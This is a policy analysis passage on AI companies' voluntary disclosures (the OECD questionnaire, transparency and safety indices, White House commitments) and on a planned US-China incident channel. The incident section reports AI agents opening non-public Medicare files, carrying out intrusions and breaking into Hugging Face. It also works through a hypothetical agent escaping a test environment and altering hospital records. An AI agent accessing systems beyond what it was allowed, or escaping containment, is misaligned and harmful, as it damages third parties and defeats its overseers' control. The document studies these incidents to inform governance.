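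A ranking would have required the OECD to settle some of these differences, but participants strongly objected to the idea, saying that it could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. Their concern is reasonable, because if Microsoft lost marks for admitting that benchmarks are weak, its next report would presumably leave the admission out. But if nobody compares the reports, the best developer gets no more credit than an average one and loses the reason to disclose that Milgrom identified. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies may resist better comparison because it would expose gaps in their own practices.

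### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, during a meeting of G7 ministers in Paris. Participants in the first round had asked for clearer guidance, simpler forms and separate questions for different kinds of organisation. Respondents such as consultancies and telephone companies had struggled with questions about training data they never handled, and one respondent, TELUS Digital, had marked several sections as not applicable.

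Version 2.0 distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. According to OECD (2026), it also has a simpler, more structured form, covers AI agents, and links to an OECD catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy. Organisations from seven countries tested it first. The main aim of the update was to bring in more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms.

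Respondents also helped with the drafting. Microsoft contributed to the task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia. Companies' advice is useful because they know which questions they can answer, but they are unlikely to propose the questions they would least like to receive. Helping to write the questions also does not guarantee that an organisation will answer them. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force for the original version submitted a report in the first round.

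In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues had recommended that reports include more quantitative measures and state clearly which parts an outside auditor had reviewed, when, and with what findings. The OECD's announcement of the new version mentions neither recommendation. A more structured form will make answers easier to compare, but it could also produce more identical answers, like the five about incident reports.

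### The second round

Organisations had to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in the OECD's next analysis. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November. It doesn't say when it received them, so probably 31 or slightly fewer met the cut-off.

Sixteen of the 25 first-round respondents had reported again by late November, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google. Amazon had not, and its only report was more than 12 months old, so the pilot's rules allowed the OECD to remove Amazon from the page of participants. Most of the returning respondents published their new reports about a year and a half after their first. The OECD was rewriting the form for part of that time, so the delay was not necessarily their fault.

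Pledges predicted participation much less reliably than in 2025. About 55 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, and roughly 20 of them had a published report six months later. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those without one. Some may still report, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. Anthropic reported without appearing on the list of pledges.

Nine of the 15 newcomers on 2 October were French, whereas the first round included no French organisations. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Japan, which started the process, supplied the largest national group in the first round. Encouragement from their own government seems to persuade companies to report, at least those that risk little by answering. It has not yet persuaded Mistral, France's best-known developer.

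Almost all of the growth has been outside frontier AI. Five Seoul signatories reported in 2025 and five in 2026, with Cohere replacing Amazon. It is unknown whether their answers became more specific, and the OECD has yet to publish its analysis of the second round.

### Is the questionnaire worth keeping?

The framework may help participants even if no outsider reads their reports. Several told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. These participants were volunteers describing their own effort, but their account is plausible, and the yearly forms under the Biological Weapons Convention can have a similar effect on governments. The benefit is probably greatest for a small firm that had never written down its practices.

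The common format also puts dated, attributed statements from many organisations in one place. Microsoft wrote in April 2025 that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Anthropic wrote that it publishes a model card or an addendum with each model release. If a company's conduct changes, a journalist or customer can quote its statement back to it, which is much harder with a remark at a conference.

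Companies that volunteer reports are a poor sample of the industry, so a rise from 25 reports to 35 could mean that openness is spreading or that more consultancies have noticed a free way to advertise. Bogen and colleagues found that some small firms mixed real content with promotion. They suggest that governments and large buyers should count meaningful reports in a company's favour when awarding contracts. That would give companies a stronger reason to take part, but until someone checks the reports, it would also reward the companies that make the boldest claims. The brand carries a similar risk, because customers who see the logo may never read the OECD's explicit statement that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate.

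The lack of follow-up questions would be the easiest weakness to fix, because the OECD's rules already allow it to ask for more information. The published reports of the five frontier developers show only a single round of answers. OECD staff do not assess the substance of those answers, so they have no reason to notice when one mentions "a government body" without naming it. The OECD could ask each of half a dozen frontier developers one specific question a year and publish the reply, or note that none came. This would take little work and would probably tell outsiders more than another fifty general reports. It might also lead a company or two to stop taking part, but readers would at least know which question had prompted the withdrawal.

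## Researchers' questionnaires and scorecards for AI companies

Academics and campaigners have asked AI companies more pointed questions than the OECD has, but companies can ignore them without breaking a law or a promise. These groups publish scores, and some repeat the exercise regularly, so their results can help test the idea behind most scorecards, that companies disclose more when someone compares them publicly.

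### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Since October 2023, a team based mainly at Stanford University has scored developers on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information about these models, including the sources of training data, the computation used, safety tests and the number of users. The scores are meant to encourage developers to share more, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

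For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers searched for information that ten companies had already published, scored it and let the companies dispute the scores. From 2024, the researchers asked developers to write reports covering all 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) lists the 14 developers that did so. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compare all three editions in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

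| Edition | Developers asked for a report | Reports received | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | None | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 19 | 14 (74%) | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 23 | 7 (30%) | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 round is one of the few cases in which anyone has measured how much new information a voluntary request produced. On average, companies published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company scored in both years published some. Three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, earned about half of their points from new information.

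Some answers were substantive. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computation and what hardware they had used to train their main model. Other answers were easy to give. For example, several companies said that they did not use human labour to create training data. The index records only whether a company has disclosed something, so the accuracy of these answers is mostly unknown.

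In 2025 the team asked more developers for reports than in 2024 but received seven, half as many. All seven came from companies that had also reported in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral had reported in 2024 but did not in 2025, Microsoft declined, and Stability AI did not respond. The team used public sources to compile reports on six of the companies that had not submitted one and left the other ten unscored.

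One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a firm that sells to other businesses. That is a weak excuse, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) also sell to other businesses.

Companies that sent no report did not always disclose less. Anthropic sent none, but the index's team found enough public information to credit it on all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, and on some that OpenAI did not. A company can also score high without having met its safety promises. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

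### Did companies become more secretive in 2025?

Wan and colleagues describe the drop from 58 to 41 as a reversal of the earlier progress. The companies did disclose less in some respects, but the two averages do not measure the same thing.

For 2025, the team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55 new ones. Some also became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. These changes made the index more useful but made comparisons with 2024 much less useful.

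Much of the fall in the average score from 2024 to 2025 probably came from companies that stopped taking part or never had. Every company in the 2024 average had written its own report. In 2025 the three top scorers, which averaged 78, had written reports, and the three lowest, which averaged 15, had not. The seven in between averaged 36, and four of them had written reports. If each of those seven is assigned a score of 36, the companies that reported averaged about 54, not far below the 58 of 2024, and the others averaged about 26.

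There is still evidence of real decline. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta sent a report in both years and lost 29 points, half its score. The fairest test would compare the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators, though nine is a small sample of what a developer could disclose.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety as well as openness. The first edition covered six companies in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces part of an IEEE Spectrum article. The fourth edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

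FLI emailed the 35 questions on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Some of the questions are more exacting than the OECD's, such as two about a company's relationship with each outside evaluator, including financial ties and any role in governance. FLI publishes the replies in full.

| Company | Answered in 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
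| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Five companies had also answered for the previous edition, which covered eight (Fortune, 2025). FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called this "a win for transparency". The five were not the same in 2026. FLI says that xAI failed to submit that year for the first time since the index began, so xAI was apparently one of the five in December 2025, and at least one company that had not answered then must have done so in 2026. The response rate fell from 63 to 56 percent because FLI added Mistral,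 which did not answer.

FLI marks a company down for not answering its questionnaire, but the direct penalty is small. Answering is one of ten indicators in the information sharing area, and the overall grade is the average of six areas. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally and gave a company that did not answer 0 on this one instead of 4 (an A), the company would lose 0.4 points in that area and about 0.07 overall. Reviewers choose their own weights, so the real effect varies. Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, and their scores differ by 0.01.

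The indirect penalty for not answering may be larger. Sixteen of the questions cover whistleblowing policies, which FLI included because companies disclose little about them. If a company does not answer, the reviewers have only its public documents, and FLI concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The companies that answered averaged 1.83 and the others 0.58, but this gap does not show how much answering helped, because by Milgrom's argument companies with better practices have more to gain from describing them. Similarly, xAI's fall to an F cannot be attributed to its silence, since the reviewers also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

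Mistral did not answer FLI's questionnaire, although FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that "we reached out many, many times" (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral says the index is unfair to models that anyone can download. Z.ai also releases such models, and it answered the questionnaire.

Companies have a better reason to be wary of the index. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that openly disagrees can lose marks for its opinion, even if it has hidden nothing. That risk makes it easier for a reluctant company to dismiss the whole questionnaire as campaigning.

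### The promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and sharing information about risks. The White House created no procedure for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

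In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public documents rather than a questionnaire to assess whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two people separately scored every company on every indicator, and agreed 76 percent of the time before discussing the rest. Vague wording, such as "protecting children", caused many of the disagreements.

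The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in the second averaged 45 percent.

Protection of model weights had the least public evidence of the eight commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, and the average was 17 percent. (One passage of the study gives 22.9 percent, but that does not match the company scores.) The next lowest was the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent. Scores on some individual indicators were lower still. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and no company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI.

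The highest average, 92 percent for marking AI-generated sound and images, is partly an artefact. Companies that make no such models passed automatically.

### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have acted. If ten of the 16 companies had a programme against insider threats and only one mentioned it publicly, the score would still be 6 percent.

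Companies can have good reasons for not disclosing such information. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them, and some signatories largely do not develop models and so have few weights to guard.

Researchers can also miss information that companies have published. For the 2025 transparency index, the team searched for public information on six companies by hand, while an AI agent searched separately. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. The team used both sets of results, but a project that relied on either search alone would have recorded some published facts as absent.

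A point on a scorecard does not prove good practice. Meta received credit for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The low scores do show that outsiders cannot confirm that the companies kept their promises. Some companies could probably say more about weight security without helping a thief, since at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators. Companies have also answered direct questions. In 2024, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments include a public report after, for example, six months. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its promises and what it has done to meet them, though the page is the company's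 own account.

### Does public comparison make companies disclose more?

The new disclosures of 2024 are the strongest evidence that public scoring leads companies to disclose more. Companies gave the Stanford team facts they had not published before, in a format the team had designed, and some set up internal procedures to do so. The scoring, or the request that came with it, very probably caused at least some of this.

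Evidence from 2025 is more limited but easier to interpret, because the indicators did not change during the round. The team sent each company its provisional scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their information on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. Some of the increase may have come from companies pointing out documents the team had missed, and a little came from more consistent scoring. This evidence supports asking follow-up questions, which the OECD has not visibly done, more than it supports ranking companies.

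Human rights committees seem to get better reports by questioning the same governments repeatedly, but half of the developers that reported to the transparency index in 2024 did not report in 2025. Downs and colleagues would expect fewer replies as questions become more demanding, and the index's new indicators were more demanding. Chayes and Chayes's explanation better fits the case of the company that said it was too busy.

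Rankings may also pressure only companies that fear coming last. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a scorecard can lift a company from 15 points to 35 but no further. It had not lifted xAI or Midjourney even that far. Both scored 14 in 2025, though the team had not scored either company before.

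Companies can also disclose information mainly to earn points. That information can still be useful, but the incentive favours facts that are easy to disclose. In 2025, nine of the 13 companies named their computing provider, which is easy for most of them to do, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each satisfied at most three of the 34 indicators on data, computation and other inputs to training. Companies may also publish a fact for one edition and omit it from the next, as AI21 Labs did with its energy figures.

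The effect of scorecards is hard to measure, mainly because no one knows what the same companies would have published without them. Between the first two editions of the transparency index, developers were also answering the British government and following the final negotiations over the European Union's AI law. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* claims only that the index improves transparency "in tandem with other interventions". There is also no unscored group of similar companies for comparison, because the projects try to include every important developer.

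Research on carbon emissions shows how a comparison group helps researchers estimate the effect of a reporting requirement. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that when Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to similar European firms. However, this was a legal duty, and the result measures a change in conduct rather than in disclosure. Saeri and colleagues' experience suggests that researchers cannot count on a reply. They reached 173 of the world's largest companies by email, inviting them to correct or add to the record of what the companies had published about AI risks, and 16 responded.

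The Stanford team could test more fairly whether publicly comparing companies leads them to disclose more, without leaving any company out. It could ask every developer for the same information but, for the first year, publish scores on only a randomly chosen half of the indicators. If companies then disclosed more on that half than on the other, the public comparison would be the likely reason.

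## The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. About two weeks later the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their agreement is at most politically binding, and neither government has announced a penalty for not using the channel.

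### How the news travelled in 2026

OpenAI learned what its agent had done at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after the fact, and told the Australian government 10 to 40 days later. A hotline between governments would not have shortened either delay, because a government can't use it to report an incident until it knows about the incident.

Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had carried out intrusions in May, at least three months earlier. It did so only after a press report, and it is unclear when Google found out about the intrusions.

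Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

| Incident | Date | How the news came out | When the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini intrusions | May | Press report, then Google's confirmation in September | Unclear |
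| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | August |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 20 July |

As far as is publicly known, none of this news first passed from one government to another. OpenAI could contact the Australian authorities directly. An American company whose agent had opened files at a Chinese ministry would probably consult its lawyers and then the US government before telling the Chinese government. Notifying a rival is therefore likely to involve more steps and less goodwill.

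### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. More than two years then passed without another round, which Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, found remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By September, the two governments had specific incidents from the summer to discuss. Washington intended to bring up attacks by AI when Xi visited the White House, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

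On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". China's state news agency, Xinhua, was vaguer and mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

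The two governments described the summit's result in separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

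"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't. This probably makes no practical difference.

More importantly, the "notification mechanism" of 20 September had become a "bilateral communication channel" in both texts. A government that joins a notification mechanism can be expected to volunteer bad news, but a communication channel might be only a phone line, and a government could fully comply with the agreement just by answering calls.

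The dialogue, which is separate from the channel, is for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, so its meetings can follow a schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats both as voluntary confidence-building measures and notes that neither has enforcement or verification.

Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. His account again included volunteering news, but only of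 serious incidents. It is unknown whether China accepts either the volunteering or the limit to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, and the White House had not published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) records that Xinhua did quote Xi as wanting to ensure "that AI remains under human control", but this is much less specific.

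Neither that Straits Times article nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions progress on the incident channel. The next opportunity for progress is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January will compete with the channel for the leaders' attention there.

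### What the texts leave open

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give. Nothing published since has settled either point.

Experts disagree about which incidents should count. Paul Triolo, a Chinese technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the incidents of 2026 had occurred between the US and China, Triolo's test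 would have covered all of them, while Chan's would probably have excluded the Australian case, in which the agent opened files but is not known to have damaged anything.

Neither threshold is obviously better. A low one would produce so many trivial alerts that officials might stop reading them. A high one would let a government stay silent while it decides how bad the damage is, which may take weeks. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson also distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much more useful for accidents and unexpected behaviour, since a government that has ordered an attack will not send a warning about it.

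The staffing is also unclear. In 2024 the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies played a supporting role. Geopolitechs thinks Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady relations, while Washington saw them as a matter of national security and technology governance. If one side sends diplomats and the other sends security officials, they could easily come prepared to discuss different things.

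The Treasury has led for the United States in 2026, though it deals with China on trade and doesn't test AI models. A treasury secretary can get a counterpart's attention, but someone else will have to read server logs, at any hour. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators.

It is also unclear whether a government may use the channel to ask questions or only to send warnings. Bessent spoke of alerts, and a channel limited to those works when the agent's country of origin notices the incident first. But the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did when it knew about the break-in before OpenAI had identified its own agents. The same could happen to a Chinese hospital or an American power company, whose government would want to ask whether the agent belonged to the other side, whether anyone had sent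 it deliberately and how to stop it.

The texts don't specify what happens if a government doesn't reply, either. The Vienna Document gives a questioned state 48 hours to reply and then allows a meeting. The US-China channel has no public deadline and no other members to attend such a meeting. An ignored government could complain to the press, raise the matter at the next summit or assume the worst.

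Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes an arrangement that would fill most of these gaps, with shared definitions, routine information exchange, notification procedures and a consultation after each incident. The consultation would give the channel an escalation step, because officials would know they had to discuss a poor answer later. The plan has a coordinating group above several specialist ones, with seats for technical officials and industry. It might take years to build, but the two governments could begin with something much smaller, such as an agreed one-page form.

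### Companies have to report first

Triolo argued that before either government can notify the other, it needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on which of those incidents to pass on.

The first step needs more than good relations with companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous and depends on trust, while incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets defined criteria. A government that relies on information sharing will learn only what companies are comfortable telling it, and they are unlikely to volunteer news of an intrusion into a foreign hospital.

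*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a possible American system modelled on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and hazardous biological research. Companies would define what counts as an incident before one occurs. When one did occur, they would promptly notify a government agency so that it could help contain the damage, and afterwards they would improve their security. Defining incidents in advance is probably the most useful step for a channel to Beijing, because it stops a company from deciding what counts as an incident after it has seen its own logs.

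One could object to Triolo that governments have other ways to learn about incidents. Journalists uncovered the Gemini intrusions, and Hugging Face reported its own. Intelligence agencies presumably notice some as well. So a government harmed by an incident could use the channel now, without a reporting law, by asking about what it had seen.

But without such a law, the reply would depend on the goodwill of the company that caused the incident. OpenAI's notice to Australia shows that companies will sometimes come forward, although OpenAI sent it at least ten days after learning of the incident.

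The Chinese government has more control over its companies than the US government does, so it may be able to order them to report incidents more easily. But those reports wouldn't necessarily be accurate. Officials in Wuhan were afraid to pass information to their superiors, and an engineer at a Chinese AI company could have the same fear.

### One incident, six handovers

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased agent on a Monday when it gets out of the test environment and enters the network of a hospital group in Chengdu, China. The agent reads files on nine machines and alters appointment records on three others. By Tuesday the hospitals are turning patients away. Assume that both governments want the channel to work and that nobody lies.

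| Handover | What happens | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Logs to engineer | A routine check finds the intrusion on Thursday | Three days |
| 2. Engineer to managers and lawyers | "Twelve machines, three altered" becomes "possible access to a third-party system" | The scale of the damage |
| 3. Company to American agency | The company reports on Friday, after deciding which agency to tell | The whole report, if the company thinks it falls below the threshold |
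| 4. Agency to the office that runs the channel | Officials remove details of the model, which would show a rival what it can do | The facts that would help the hospitals find and remove the agent |
| 5. Washington to Beijing | A short warning about "a network in south-west China" arrives on Saturday | Technical meaning, if neither duty officer is a specialist |
| 6. Beijing to the hospitals | The ministry looks for a matching incident | The match itself, if the hospitals have reported a software fault |

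If each of the six handovers preserves 80 percent of the useful detail, only about 26 percent reaches Chengdu. Cutting out two handovers, for example by letting technical staff in the two countries talk directly, would raise the share to 41 percent. The 80 percent figure is invented, but the losses multiply in the same way at any other rate, because an official at the fifth stage can't restore what a lawyer removed at the second.

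Timing may cause a worse problem. Chinese investigators might trace the traffic to American servers by Wednesday, a day before the developer notices anything. If Beijing asks about it that afternoon, Washington will truthfully reply that it knows of no American operation against a hospital. When Washington then announces on Saturday that an American system was responsible, it will look to an official in Beijing as if the first reply was a lie that had been found out.

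A careful duty officer would avoid a denial on Wednesday. The officer could reply that the government does not yet know, but will ask each of its leading developers and answer by Friday. Only a handful of companies could have built such an agent, so asking them would be quick if the government had the right to do so and a phone number for each. The request would also prompt the developer to check its logs a day early.

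The reverse case would be harder in one respect, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download. An agent running on a Chinese model might therefore belong to a criminal group in a third country. Beijing could honestly answer that it did not know who was using the agent, but Washington would have little reason to believe that answer.

### Rivalry as an obstacle and a reason

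Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who expect Beijing to retaliate against further restrictions with its own. Straight after the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that regards the other country's models as weapons will hesitate to share information about failures in its own models.

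An honest alert can also reveal what an unreleased model can do or how little its developer can control it. If the alert concerns an intrusion at home, it also shows the other side which networks are weak. Triolo thinks the channel would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information it carried, and neither has said how it would do that.

One argument for a special line between Washington and Beijing is that they distrust each other, whereas friendly governments have little need for one. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describe cases in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation. Either government might then have only minutes to decide what the other intended. A text from Tsinghua CISS warns that either side could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident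 for deliberate escalation because the two powers deeply distrust each other.

These arguments are compatible because, although rivals will send each other fewer messages than friends do, a single message that prevents retaliation could matter more than years of routine exchanges between allies such as the US and Australia. Such a message works only if the recipient believes it. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

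A bare assurance can't show that an intrusion was an accident, since an attacker would give the same one. Suppose that 20 of every 100 intrusions are deliberate and that every government whose systems are involved claims it was an accident. After hearing the claim, the victim should still put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 percent. Suppose the victim also asks for the details it needs to shut the agent out. Perhaps 60 of the 80 innocent governments would supply them, but only 2 of the 20 attackers would, because the details would ruin the attack.

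| Reply | Innocent | Deliberate | Chance of a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was an accident", with working details | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| "It was an accident", without details | 20 | 18 | 47% |

The numbers are made up, but they show that the channel should carry technical evidence, such as a list of affected machines or a command that stops the agent. A call between leaders can convey tone, and Sisson is right that news affecting nuclear command should reach them quickly, but a leader's assurance needs technical evidence to be credible. The victim can try the stop command, for example, and see whether it works.

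The 20 innocent governments that withhold details can fairly complain that protecting a trade secret has made them look guilty. They might avoid this by agreeing in advance to share a minimum set of facts that help the victim and reveal little about the model. They could start with the addresses and times of the connections.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests limiting the wider talks to narrowly defined risks that can be treated as technical problems, and keeping them separate from any export-control talks. That is sensible advice for the channel too, but it will be hard to follow while the same treasury secretary speaks for his government on chips, tariffs and AI incidents, often in the same week.

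### Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in 1998, provides for meetings between officers to discuss dangerous encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft. It does not provide for a hotline. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. Even with the agreement in place, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would take their calls.

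The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone link. China has treated such contacts as something it can withdraw when it is angry. The maritime meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, during the break, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon asked for a secure call between the defence chiefs the same day, but China declined. Its defence ministry later said the American action had not created the proper atmosphere for talks.

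China refused the call in 2023 as a protest. It was presumably able to answer, so better equipment would not have helped. Beijing could treat an AI channel the same way, and might be more likely to, since a dispute over chips could lead it to suspend the channel just when the two countries' AI policies were causing the most friction. Washington can also let a channel lapse. The Geneva dialogue on AI did not survive the change of American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the dialogue was staffed.

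The maritime talks have done better since April 2024, with officers meeting twice a year. They met in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit, reviewed a code for unplanned encounters at sea and agreed an agenda for 2027. At the September summit the two governments had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that talks last when they are regular and narrow and both sides see some value in them. They don't claim that this prevents suspensions, and the maritime record would not support that.

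Regular use could still make silence easier to interpret, since a channel used only for alarms is also quiet when one side is hiding an incident. Each government could send a short monthly message listing the incidents its companies had reported or stating that there were none. A false "none" would be an explicit lie that later evidence could expose, so it would be riskier than saying nothing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for developing a habit of talking before an emergency. The monthly message would give duty officers a reason to talk, and a missing one would show that the line had stopped working before either government needed it.

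## Information requests in AI law and treaty drafts

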